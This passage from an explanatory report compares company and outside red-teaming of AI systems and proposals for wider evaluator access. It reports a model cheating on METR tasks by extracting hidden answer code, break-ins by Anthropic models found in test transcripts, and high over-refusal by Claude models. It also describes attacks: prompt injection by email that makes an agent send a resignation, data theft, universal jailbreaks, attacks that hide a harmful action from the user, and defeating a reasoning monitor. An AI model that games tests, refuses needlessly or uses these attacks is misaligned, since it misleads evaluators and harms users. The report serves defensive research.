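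Better audit logs can also create legal exposure. The law firm Redgrave, cited by Office 365 for IT Pros, warns that if a log shows Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit may demand them. Copilot may have opened some of those files only briefly while looking for an answer. By fixing the log, Microsoft made employees' actions easier to trace and may have given their employers more documents to hand over.

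Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, promised in August 2026 to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some dangers appear only across several interactions. To address this, it describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert, but its staff cannot read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

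Anthropic announced a similar compromise in September. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of activity for serious misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo and other large banks helped shape the design, since many work under strict rules about who may see their data.

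Both systems reduce what a thief could steal from the AI company and leave much of the investigation to the customer. That works well for a bank when an employee misuses an account or someone steals a password. It works less well if the people running the customer's account are misusing the model, because Anthropic's alerts would go to them. OpenAI would still receive a signal and could restrict the account, but its staff would have to judge the case without reading the conversations, which the customer could decline to share.

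## What company red teams and outside researchers have each found

The flaws a red team finds seem to depend more on which parts of the system it tests and what it looks for than on who employs it. Internal red teams at the companies that hold the logs have far more access than outsiders, but the published evidence only partly supports the idea that they find different flaws.

### Several teams, one product

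OpenAI's staff and more than half a dozen outside groups tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of their findings. However, the groups didn't all test the same version or look for the same flaws, and OpenAI describes some of their work in much more detail than the rest.

OpenAI's staff looked for injected instructions that could make the agent leak data, while several cybersecurity organisations did similar work. The system card gives the model's scores on tests that drew on red teamers' scenarios, alongside scores for Operator, an earlier browsing agent that OpenAI had run on two models. It doesn't report how many people took part, how long they spent, how many attacks they tried or how many worked.

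| Share of attacks resisted in the visual browser | ChatGPT Agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must fetch first | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT Agent was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but Operator with o3 was better at preventing theft. VentureBeat printed the ChatGPT Agent and GPT-4o figures under the heading "Security improvements after red team discoveries" and left out the o3 figures. The figures come from different products, so they don't measure how much the red teamers improved ChatGPT Agent.

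OpenAI published more about its biology tests, in which 16 red teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions. They thought the agent's answers were unsafe in 110 of them, though only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The other 69 seemed safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious.

These figures don't give a success rate. A submission could contain several conversations, and the red teamers submitted only what they thought worth reporting, so the number of attempts is unknown. VentureBeat nevertheless gives 110 as the number of attacks. It also describes a single team of 16 security researchers who had 40 hours and found seven universal exploits. According to the system card, the 16 were biology specialists, FAR.AI had the 40 hours, and UK AISI found the seven exploits.

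Besides finding three partial vulnerabilities, FAR.AI was concerned that the biology safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat much of the system. FAR.AI still concluded that the agent resisted biology jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI doesn't say what access FAR.AI had.

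SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals to find out what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. Two of its virologists spent about 10 hours attacking the agent by hand. During SecureBio's wider tests, the agent suddenly switched from working through long chains of searches and calculations to answering after one short step of about 15 seconds, and it scored below the older o3 model on the questions affected. The card calls this an "apparent change" and doesn't explain it. Invited testers can evidently run into the same unannounced changes as ordinary users.

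OpenAI also gave people without a biology background hour-long quizzes on creating biological threats. The average score on one quiz was 50.5% with the agent's help and 44.7% without it; on the other, it was 36.9% with help and 37.8% without. The study had enough participants to detect only a large effect, so it can't rule out a modest one.

The government testers found other kinds of flaws. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, and CAISI found software flaws. OpenAI writes that CAISI's work built on the company's internal testing, so OpenAI's staff had presumably examined the product and missed the software flaws.

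Most of these groups found the kind of flaw OpenAI had asked them to look for. Biologists reported biological dangers, and CAISI, whose team included experts in cybersecurity and in agent hijacking, reported a combination of the two. Readers cannot compare these findings with those of OpenAI's staff without knowing what the staff found. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws outside testers reported, so the results no longer show how hard it is to find new ones.

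### What internal access made possible

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work to argue that red teams should attack whole systems, partly because an attack developed on a model may not work on the product. Microsoft's team had been testing whole systems, so it is at least one exception to Majumdar and colleagues' accusation that AI red teams neglect them.

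One operation concerned a service that used AI to process videos. The service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, so an attacker might have reached Microsoft's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. Exploiting this ordinary software flaw didn't involve tricking a model.

Little of the published work depended on being inside Microsoft. Of the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, four began with access to a model through an API, and the video case began with a scan of the services the application used. Outsiders can often do both. The team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, which usually require full access to a model.

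Microsoft's products were vulnerable to a type of attack that the company understood. To illustrate their approach, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a hypothetical scammer's email that makes an assistant output a malicious link. They published this in January 2025, the same month that outside researchers first demonstrated EchoLeak, which also began with an email and sent data out through a web address.

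Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attackers that kept rewriting a malicious instruction until Gemini sent them a fictional user's private data, such as a passport number. Developing an effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on the older model, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 itself were more successful. The best new attack hidden in an email worked 53.6% of the time, and the best one in a calendar event worked 94.6% of the time, compared with 100% on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the replayed attacks alone. Adding a warning to the prompt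 cut the calendar attack's success rate to 6.2%, but such a warning might also stop Gemini from sharing data when the user wants it to.

Google's staff could test versions of Gemini with and without each defence, attack them thousands of times with no risk of a ban, and use the results in training. Some of their attack methods also used the model's output probabilities, which show how close it came to producing what the attacker wanted. But the method that usually worked best needed only the output itself, so an outsider with an API account could have tried something similar.

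Shi and colleagues tested the model without the extra guardrails in Google's products, so their percentages don't measure how often an attack on the Gemini app would work. An internal team with access to the whole product may still have good reasons to test only the model.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim for internal access in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user, and OpenAI tests it with an automated attacker that tries each idea on a simulated copy of the agent. The simulator returns the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from the public. This reasoning shows why an attempt failed, whereas an outside attacker would often learn only that it had. OpenAI also counts its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power as advantages.

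In OpenAI's published example, the attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks took tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI says some used strategies "that did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports". It responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it.

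This is the clearest published claim that insiders find different flaws, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it, because the company doesn't say how many new strategies there were or what they involved. The underlying weakness was already known. Fortune notes that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that indirect prompt injection threatens all AI browsers.

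### Public competitions

Outsiders can make up for some of their lack of access by recruiting many testers. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The competition covered 22 models in 44 invented scenarios, and competitors got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had specified.

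Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A tester who only typed prompts would have seriously underestimated the danger. These rates are higher than the overall success rate of 3.4% per attempt because a session could include several attempts.

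The competition's agents used simulated tools, as AgentDojo's do, so even two million attempts could not have revealed a flaw in a real product's software.

A later competition set a harder task. In most scenarios, competitors had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then reply to the user without revealing it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that competitors were running out of attacks.

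These rates don't predict how often real attacks succeed. The competitors could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew what action they had to trigger, information real attackers usually lack. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Outside researchers, like companies, have good reasons to withhold what they find. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on an open model but on none of the closed ones.

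OpenAI later used the same scenarios to compare people with GPT-Red, its successor to the Atlas attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that human red teamers broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red broke it in 84%. Both faced the same model and goals, which makes this a much fairer comparison than most, but OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made. It had also trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. The result shows that a well-funded automated attacker can find many more flaws of a known type, but it doesn't isolate the effect of internal access.

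OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a "novel class" of attack based on fake reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed imitating a model's own reasoning as a common strategy among human competitors. OpenAI may mean something narrower, but its description is too brief to tell.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Google's experience is a reason to be careful with this figure. GPT-Red adapts its attacks, so the test is harder than replaying old prompts, but an attacker using different methods might succeed considerably more often.

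### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, simultaneously according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Unusually, the outside testers had the same skills as insiders. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through a public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

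Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests, though OpenAI (2025) doesn't list which ones. The tests could therefore show how the models tended to behave, but not whether Claude's or ChatGPT's filters would have stopped a harmful answer.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for false statements, which avoided errors but made the models less useful. VentureBeat reported that the Claude models were better at subtle sabotage in a test that both companies used.

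OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results of its tests on Claude as an exact comparison. In one test, it replayed conversations its red teamers had developed to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, but a model can look robust against attacks developed on a different model, as Google found with Gemini 2.5. In another test, the automated grader wrongly marked some of Claude's responses as failures.

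Anthropic's findings about OpenAI's models mostly matched what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI was working on the main weaknesses, including sycophancy and willingness to help with misuse. It said the most useful additions were unusual scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. This suggests that equally skilled insiders and outsiders find much the same flaws in the same model, although OpenAI had an obvious reason to say that nothing important had surprised it.

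### Do insiders find different flaws?

The table sets the main tests side by side.

| Tester and target | Access | Time | Flaws found | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, ChatGPT Agent | Internal | Not given | Not listed; they looked for data-leaking injections | Scores for the model |
| Biology experts, ChatGPT Agent | Pre-release web interface | Not given | Potentially dangerous biology answers | Numbers of submissions |
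| FAR.AI, ChatGPT Agent | Not given | 40 hours | Partial ways past the biology safeguards | A count and an overall opinion |
| UK AISI, ChatGPT Agent | Monitor's reasoning and policy text | Four rounds | Universal jailbreaks | A count |
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Not given | Software flaws combined with hijacking | Effects and a success rate |
| Microsoft's red team, over 100 products | Internal | Over 80 operations | Harmful answers, injections, software flaws | Five case studies |
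| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Model without product guardrails | Not given | Injections | Methods and success rates |
| OpenAI's staff, Atlas | Hidden reasoning and knowledge of defences | Not given | Long, multi-step injections | One example |
| Competitors in 2025, 22 models | Anonymous agents with simulated tools | Four weeks | Injections and broken rules | Success rates and some examples |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's models | API, with some safeguards relaxed | Not given | Jailbreaks and other bad behaviour | Results and examples |

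The right-hand column seriously limits any comparison. Microsoft chose five cases from more than 80 operations, and OpenAI chose one Atlas attack. OpenAI's staff may have found and fixed a dozen software flaws in ChatGPT Agent before CAISI saw it, and the system card would not show this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in six earlier exercises, mostly by companies, only half of which had led to the publication of specific harmful examples. No standard required further disclosure.

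Outsiders' results are skewed too, towards whatever earns money or attention. The Gray Swan competition paid for speed, for being first and for the number of successes. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find a single universal jailbreak that would get answers to all ten of its questions, so someone whose method worked on six had little reason to write it up. Security companies get much more publicity from a named attack that steals emails than from showing that a filter is slightly worse than it should be. Feffer and colleagues also found that crowds with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, which may leave harder subjects untested.

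Testers with more access also tend to have more time and skill. UK AISI had more of all three than most outside testers, and OpenAI's automated attackers combine privileged access with a great deal of computing power. When such a team finds more flaws, the published results rarely show which advantage was responsible. The cross-tests come closest to holding skill constant, but they covered models without much of their scaffolding.

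Company red teams and outside researchers have both found injections, jailbreaks and faults in conventional software, so the types of flaw they find overlap. Selective publication can hide further examples, but it doesn't change this conclusion.

Some differences between what company red teams and outside researchers can find come from access, not from what either group chose to publish. Outsiders had never seen Anthropic's private test transcripts, so they could not have found the break-ins in them. Only people with internal access can read hidden reasoning, remove one safeguard at a time or retrain a model after a failure. For flaws that both groups can find, the evidence that this access helps testers understand and repair them is much stronger than the evidence that it leads to different discoveries.

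Outsiders also find flaws that companies have missed or left alone, and it isn't always clear which. The flaws CAISI found were new to OpenAI, but OpenAI had known about the image flaw in ChatGPT for more than a year when Rehberger planted a memory that used it to leak conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among its reasons for inviting outside assessments. Outside testing can be just as useful when it shows that a known flaw is worse than the company thought.

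The best-supported difference in findings comes from what people tested, regardless of who employed them. Google's staff and the Gray Swan competitors tested models and found ways to make them misbehave. Microsoft's red team, CAISI and the researchers behind EchoLeak tested assembled products and also found failures in the software around the model. This difference would exist whatever the publication policies or prizes, because a test can't find flaws in a component it leaves out.

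## Proposals for giving outside researchers more access

Outside researchers may leave parts of a system untested because they fear a lawsuit or a ban, don't know where to report what they find, or lack the information to test a filter or a memory store properly. Most proposals for wider access address one of these obstacles. Together, these proposals would give researchers much more access to the system prompt and the moderation layer than to memory and logs.

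### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Researchers have to try to break a safeguard to test it, and in early 2024 the terms of service of most popular AI products forbade this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's pictures. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

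Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. In the US, companies could otherwise sue under laws against unauthorised access to computers or bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. A *technical safe harbor* is a promise not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to offer a fair appeal if the company does. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. If a flaw exposed private data, they would have to stop testing, report the flaw and delete any copies of the data.

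Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mainly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the promise much less useful to a critic. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the new scope ambiguous. Safe harbors for AI red teamers apparently hadn't become standard by 2025, when Majumdar and colleagues were still recommending them.

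Criminals might claim to be researchers. That wouldn't help them much against a lawsuit, because a court could look at what they had done. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder, because the company has to do it while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits vet researchers, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Thieves would want those keys, so companies would still need to watch how people used them.

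A company's safe harbor protects researchers against civil lawsuits but not criminal prosecution, and producing certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose. Researchers with this protection still see only prompts and replies, but they can keep testing any part of the system that their account reaches.

Protection from reprisals would most help research on the moderation layer, since testing a filter means sending the prompts most likely to get an account banned. It might also help research on tools, because Longpre and colleagues think uncertainty about reprisals may push researchers towards milder subjects and away from attacks on tool use. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out people who were too worried to start. The researchers who found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak published their findings,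 so those cases can't show how many others gave up.

### Somewhere to send a flaw report

OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on planted memories because it considered the flaw a safety issue, not a security one. Other reporters face the same confusion about which flaws count. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Google's programme for security flaws recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous. Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

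The group's reporting tool is also called FLARE-AI. It follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Shayne Longpre, in defining a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Rehberger's report would have met this definition. On the form, reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must take to the proper authorities instead. Their answers determine which other questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory.

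The reporter can then send the same report to any number of developers, government agencies and public databases. This matters because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Majumdar and colleagues propose a similar subscription-based exchange where Meta, for example, would automatically receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

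A report of a flaw in scaffolding has to identify the product as well as the model. Grok's fault in July 2025 affected the bot on X but no other service, so engineers told only the model's name would have looked in the wrong place. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. A better form would solve only part of the problem, because outsiders often can't find out which version they used.

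Collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would create an attractive target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still gets a copy. A careful reporter would send the details to the affected developers first, and to public databases only after the flaw is fixed.

Shared reporting can spread knowledge that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but it doesn't open any of the six parts to inspection. For example, a coordinating body or public database could have warned customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log, which Microsoft didn't plan to announce. However, FLARE-AI doesn't oblige developers to repair flaws. Its designers have tested whether security researchers can use the form, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

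### Three levels of access

Safe harbors and reporting forms help people who test from outside. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* instead covers what a company should give evaluators it invites to test a model before release. Casper, who led the main paper on the limits of black-box testing, co-wrote it. The paper defines three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3, which combine the depth of access to the model, the amount of information and the time allowed.

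AL1 counts as black-box access but gives evaluators much more than an ordinary account does. They can question the model before release, read its written reasoning, turn its filters on and off, and try versions from different stages of training or without the training that makes it refuse requests. The company also gives them the system prompt, a description of the model's tools and permissions, and details of how its filters work and how well, and tells them whether its own test results conflict with theirs. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

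AL2 adds grey-box access for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors. Evaluators can train the model on their own data, change how it chooses words and see each classifier's response. They also receive *log-probabilities*, which show how likely the model was to choose each piece of text. The company explains how it configured the tools and ran its own tests. According to the paper, companies can clearly provide AL2 access today.

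Log-probabilities can save an enormous number of attempts. Suppose a model starts to answer a dangerous question once in every 10,000 tries and refuses the rest of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer, an evaluator who sees only replies would need

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of alternative openings might notice the small chance of a different answer in a single refusal. They would still have to check that the rest of the answer was harmful, since a model can begin helpfully and then refuse.

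AL3 adds white-box access to the model's activations and gradients, and access to the filters themselves, the scaffolding design, and the company's full test reports and transcripts. It is meant for models far more capable than earlier ones when their release depends on the evaluation, or for cases where technical protections make this access safe. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

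The access levels partly overlap. The paper describes AL1 as providing "minimal information", but AL1 includes details about filters that the paper's own classification puts in the middle category. According to the text, evaluations are longer at AL2, but the tables list the same minimum of 20 business days for both levels. An evaluator offered "AL2" should still ask exactly what that includes.

### What each level shows of the scaffolding

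The paper deals with dangerous capabilities, not the security of whole products, but some of its requirements would help with both.

| Part | AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What the model can reach | How the system connects to data | How it filters outside material |
| Tools | Available tools and permissions | Private configuration details | How the software runs the agent |
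| System prompt | The text | Nothing specific | How the software builds prompts |
| Moderation | Design, performance and an off switch | Classifiers' responses | The classifiers and their thresholds |
| Memory | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Logs | Not listed | Not listed | Transcripts of the company's tests, but no records of customers' use |

Moderation gets the most attention at every level. AL1 alone would let an evaluator tell whether the model refused a request or the filter blocked it. AL1 would also require companies to list their safety measures, so evaluators would have known to look for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. AL2 might have shown them when the safeguard was active, if the company had counted its trigger as one of the classifiers.

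Outside researchers would get access to the other parts later, if at all. An evaluator reading Grok's official system prompt wouldn't have seen the obsolete instructions that returned in July 2025. AL3's description of how the software builds a prompt might have omitted them too, because xAI's staff didn't know they were there.

AL3 comes closest to giving outside researchers access to the logs. It covers transcripts of the company's own tests. With this access, an outside evaluator could have found the break-ins by Anthropic's models before Anthropic did, but would have had to search a very large number of transcripts.

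None of the levels includes access to stored memories, so an evaluator would still have to test memory by planting an entry and waiting for it to affect a later conversation. Companies could provide this access with fairly little effort by showing evaluators what the system stored and retrieved in test accounts.

### Leaks, privacy and cost

Anyone who can study a filter closely can learn how to get past it, and a careless or dishonest evaluator could pass that knowledge on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges this risk and recommends keeping the model on the company's servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts limited to their task, and recording what they do. Especially sensitive documents could stay in a reading room at the company.

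The same precautions help protect trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk, but evaluators still remember what they have learned.

The paper concludes that companies can probably manage these risks, mainly because other industries already give inspectors confidential material under similar rules. That comparison is less reassuring for jailbreaks than for documents, since a leaked jailbreak can be useful to thousands of people within hours. Attackers have already targeted METR's systems, so it seems wise to keep material about the most sensitive filters on the developer's premises.

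The three levels pose less of a problem for users' privacy only because they exclude the parts of the system that hold most of users' private data. Test accounts would let evaluators examine memory and check that a log records what it should without reading anyone's conversations. But evaluators would need real records to find out whether criminals had already exploited a flaw.

The paper mentions two techniques that could help. A *secure enclave* is a sealed computing environment where an evaluator can run tests on data without being able to copy it. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data. Both need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models, and enclaves currently require all parties to be online at once.

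Access also takes up employees' time. The paper suggests appointing one person to deal with evaluators, as companies in other industries do for audits. A longer evaluation may delay a release, and the model may change so much during the evaluation that the results no longer describe the version customers get. This problem is worse for scaffolding because a company can edit a system prompt or retune a filter in an afternoon. Evaluators may learn more about scaffolding from modest access that continues after release than from deep access that ends before it.

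### Working conditions and independence

Evaluators often have to negotiate access with each company separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, wants to establish common terms. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, which announced the network's launch event, promised a new standard for independent evaluations.

The forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* explains that the standard requires giving evaluators enough technical access to assess what they are studying. Where relevant, it recommends giving them system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

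AEF-1 is more flexible than the three levels because it ties access to the question being studied. A team studying planted memories could argue that it needs to see stored entries, and a team studying tool use could ask for records of tool calls. However, the recommendations name only one of the six parts, system prompts, so evaluators would have to argue for access to the rest. The company is also better placed to judge what access would be sufficient, because it knows how the system works and evaluators can't ask to see a component they've never heard of.

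Even an evaluator with good access may depend on the company for payment and for permission to publish. OpenAI published parts of its agreements with outside assessors in November 2025. It offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In the published excerpts, confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement.

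A fixed payment removes the simplest incentive to flatter a company, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. The requirement for approval is more worrying. OpenAI has a good reason to remove instructions for a working attack, but the contract doesn't limit approval to such cases, so readers can't tell whether a missing result was dangerous or merely embarrassing. A narrower rule could let the company remove only defined kinds of secret and let the assessor say publicly how much is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions.

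The industry has fairly modest aims for outside assessments. Frontier Model Forum's *Third Party Assessments* (2025), a report on practices among the forum's member companies, says that such assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independence and supplement the developer's expertise. These are useful, but an assessor who only checks claims will probably miss flaws in parts of the system that the developer has said nothing about.

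### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than a voluntary standard written by evaluators, though it binds only companies that choose to sign it. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It proposes an unofficial interpretation in which AL1 is the minimum, AL2 matches what the code calls "the state of the art", and AL3 matches "more innovative" methods.

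Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Where relevant to the risk, signatories must provide the system prompt, training data, test questions and earlier results. Evaluators must also examine how well safeguards work when someone is trying to defeat them. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to the models' written reasoning.

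The code would therefore give evaluators access to system prompts and, less directly, the moderation layer. Evaluators might also get information about retrieval and tools if they could show that these affected a serious risk. The provisions the paper cites don't mention memory or records of customers' use. They also concern *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons, so they may not cover a flaw that leaks one company's emails.

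### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers are considering whether to require outside evaluation. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations.

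A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before the companies use them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations instead. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026.

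Evaluators inside a company could in principle examine all six parts. They could ask an engineer which services a tool contacts, compare an official system prompt with the text the model receives, or check whether a log has gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI tried versions of this arrangement in 2026. But testing a model doesn't automatically include reading customers' stored memories or months of logs, so the evaluators' access would depend on the powers the final law gave them. The law would also need rules to stop the government from using safety inspections to read users' private conversations.

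Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for their pay. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading developers, a government service could also be faster than a new industry of private assessors. But it warns that an understaffed agency would have little effect under another framework, which would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Inspecting scaffolding would add to the workload, because each model may appear in several products that keep changing.

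A draft bill from Anthropic would instead have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and let developers pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found certain imminent dangers would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. That duty would prevent a company from hiding the most serious findings, but it wouldn't apply to an ordinary flaw in memory or retrieval. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

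Hashim and colleagues report that even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act soon, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will need to settle quickly whether they may examine the products' scaffolding or only the models, and who can approve what they publish.

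## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let in *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a developer with negotiated access to its internal systems. They will be there before the auditors that the White House wants AI developers to hire. They can study training runs and internal records that no customer sees, but the companies largely set the terms.

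### The usual arrangement before embedding

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under arrangements that had been usual for outside evaluations until then. OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. It also received written answers to questions about risk and a guide to setting up the software around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

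METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. This was difficult because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not trust any of these estimates, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

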